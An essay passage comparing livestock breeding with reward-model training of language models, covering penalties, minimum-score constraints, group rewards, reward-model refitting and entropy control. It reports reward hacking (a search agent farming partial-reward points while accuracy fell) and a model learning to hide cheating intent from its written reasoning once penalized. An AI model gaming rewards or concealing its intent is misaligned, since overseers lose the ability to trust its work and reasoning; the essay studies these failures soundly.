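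Selecting for an additional trait can reduce the gain in the original one. In a simulation by Sánchez-Molano and colleagues, giving fitness a quarter of the weight reduced the gain in production by 8% but slowed the genetic decline in fitness by only about a third. Giving it half the weight reversed the decline but halved the gain in production.

Dairy farmers want fertility for its own sake, but what developers add to a reward is often only a sign of good work, which gives a policy more ways to score well without doing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. It learned to collect those points while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of its answers did not help, and the paper concludes that the structure of the reward was at fault.

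Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, though they did not test this. In the earlier example of a model that tells jokes, the reward's covariance with jokes was 0.042, and the variance of jokes was 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.23. A penalty of 0.042/0.23, or 0.18 per joke, would initially hold the rate of jokes steady and slow the gain in accuracy by about 4%. Breeders use the same calculation in a restricted selection index, which improves some traits while holding another constant. The right penalty changes with the covariance, so a developer would have to keep recalculating it.

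Penalties can also have side effects. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against sycophancy by rewarding correct true-or-false verdicts. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. If the scorer detects only visible signs of a trait, a penalty can teach the model to hide the trait. Baker and colleagues found this at OpenAI in 2025 when they penalized a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it meant to cheat. In Google's training run, mentions of hacking likewise fell while the reward depended on the written reasoning.

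Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether developers can predict such effects before training. They changed how strongly reward models favoured headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, then trained policies against the altered models. They based their forecasts on the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, measured on the policy's outputs before training. The forecasts agreed across six starting policies on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. They accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length after 200 updates. These figures exclude two of the eight altered reward models because training on them made answers grow until many reached the maximum length.

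The effect on the target was harder to predict. After about 30 updates, the forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between the proxy and a target score from stronger reward models. By update 200, the ranking had reversed. Policies moved furthest under edits that, like a penalty, made headings less rewarding. A developer who chose between such edits after a short trial could therefore pick the wrong one.

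### Setting a floor

With a selection index, an animal's rapid growth can make up for its poor fertility, but breeders can prevent this by rejecting any animal whose fertility is below a minimum. Frankham, Yoo and Sheldon tested this approach in 1988 on fruit flies they selected for resistance to alcohol fumes. Reproductive fitness declined in lines selected only for resistance, but not in lines where they also discarded flies with poor reproductive fitness.

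A floor on one trait can have little effect on selection for another if the two are unrelated. Suppose a breeder rejects the least fertile fifth of a flock and keeps the fastest-growing quarter of the rest. A fifth of the flock still breeds, but the selection intensity for growth is 1.27, compared with 1.40 if the breeder had kept the fastest-growing fifth of the whole flock. This reduces the response in growth by 9%. The reduction is larger if fast growers tend to be less fertile.

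In training, a developer can maximize reward while keeping another score above a minimum. The usual method adds a penalty that grows while the score is below the minimum and shrinks while it is above. A developer who followed the suggestion from Soubki and colleagues would then not have to recalculate the penalty by hand. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same method to cap each part of a combined reward at the level beyond which more of it no longer meant better answers.

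Laidlaw and colleagues object that developers would still have to specify the constraints correctly. The fly experiment avoided much of this problem because researchers can count offspring directly. If developers required a minimum score for honesty, another learned model would normally measure it, and a policy might exploit that model too. Constrained reward training therefore still lacks a test as clear as the fly experiment.

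### Scoring the group

An accurate measurement can mislead if it covers too little. Suppose a hen in a cage of nine bullies the others, so that she lays ten more eggs than average and each of them lays three fewer. The cage as a whole then produces 14 fewer eggs. A breeder who selects hens by their individual records will spread bullying, while one who selects whole cages by their total output will select against it.

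William Muir tested selection by cage in an experiment published in 1996. He housed related hens together with untrimmed beaks, which they could use to injure one another, and bred from the families whose cages did best. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens housed alone. Yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed, largely because more hens survived. Differences in conditions between years may explain part of this rapid change.

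Developers can also score a set of outputs together, for example by rewarding all eight answers to a problem if at least one is right. This removes the pressure to make every answer the same. Researchers have trained models on such rewards to improve pass@k. These rewards address a lack of variety, whereas Muir's selection addressed harm that did not show up in individual records.

A closer counterpart would be to reward an AI agent for the results of everyone it works with, including people. Developers of multi-agent systems often use team rewards, but there is no well-established equivalent of Muir's result for language models trained on a learned reward. A team reward would still depend on a proxy for the team's success, and that proxy could be wrong.

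### Refitting the proxy

Just as breeders refit their predictions with recent records, developers can collect new judgements on the trained policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each round, they used this model to compare pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons, and optimized a small language model against that smaller reward model.

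In the first round, the target score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences when each round restarted from the original policy. This was true even when the researchers trained the reward model only on the latest comparisons, which gave it no more data than in the first round, so the improvement came from fresh examples and not just from more data.

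Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. Pig breeders, by contrast, gain almost nothing from records more than two or three generations old. One possible reason is that a policy restarted from the beginning will again produce outputs like those in the old data, whereas a herd does not return to its ancestors' genes. The experiment also had much less data than pig breeders have, so extra comparisons may have helped more.

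The improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In each round, the reward model's scores still diverged from the target's once the policy moved far enough from the outputs in the training data.

Tests with better reward models also support refitting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons with three models trained on 20,000 or 80,000. All three narrowed the gap between proxy and target and raised the target score, and the one trained on 80,000 narrowed it most. Unlike the ranking of the artificial edits, this ranking still held after 200 updates. But answers also became longer and more heavily formatted under all three, so the better models had not removed the incentives for length and formatting.

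Refitting can only correct errors that the judges recognize. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. Wolf and colleagues could not detect this in their experiment, because they treated the large reward model's judgements as correct by definition.

### Keeping and restoring variation

Breeders store frozen semen and embryos in gene banks so they can bring back lost alleles. They can also cross one line with another, as Roberts did with his large mice. An old sample or an unimproved line introduces poor alleles along with useful ones, so breeders need further generations of selection to recover the line's previous merit.

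A developer can save an exact copy of a policy, called a checkpoint, and return to it later. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average target score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Even a better reward model could not repair the policy, and the researchers attribute this to the policy's loss of entropy.

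Another method starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and trained policies, which resembles crossing a selected line back to its ancestors. In experiments, average results improved from round to round, but the runs with the worst overoptimization did not recover. Restarting each round from the original policy avoids this problem but discards the progress of earlier training.

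Controlling entropy during training keeps variation from disappearing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* by choosing which answers the model learns from. When entropy is below a set range, they leave out answers with positive advantages, which are usually the right ones. When entropy is above the range, they leave out answers with negative advantages. In their analysis, reinforcing an answer the model already favours usually lowers entropy, and discouraging one usually raises it.

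They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on up to 400,000 mathematics problems. The scores below are average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training | MATH-500 after 100,000 samples | MATH-500 after 400,000 | AIME 2025 after 100,000 | AIME 2025 after 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| GRPO with entropy control | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

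The best schedule let entropy decline gradually. A fixed entropy target worked until about 200,000 samples, then became unstable. By then the model gave few wrong answers, so the updates meant to raise entropy relied on very few examples. Breeders have a similar reason to accept some loss of variation, since a flock that kept all of its original variance would still contain many poor alleles.

The training run with plain GRPO stalled, but not all large runs do. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run with more than 100 million sampled outputs in which capabilities improved with no sign of a plateau.

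In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a program could check the answers, so keeping more variety gave the model more chances to find correct ones. With a faulty reward model, the same variety could also give it more chances to find exploits.

Quality-diversity search keeps variation in an archive outside the policy. The program sorts candidates into types, such as short and long solutions, and stores the best of each, so a high scorer of one type cannot displace candidates of another. The developer has to decide in advance which differences matter, much as a gene bank has to decide which animals to sample. The program also uses the proxy to choose the best candidate of each type, so a flaw in the proxy that affects every type could fill the archive with exploits.
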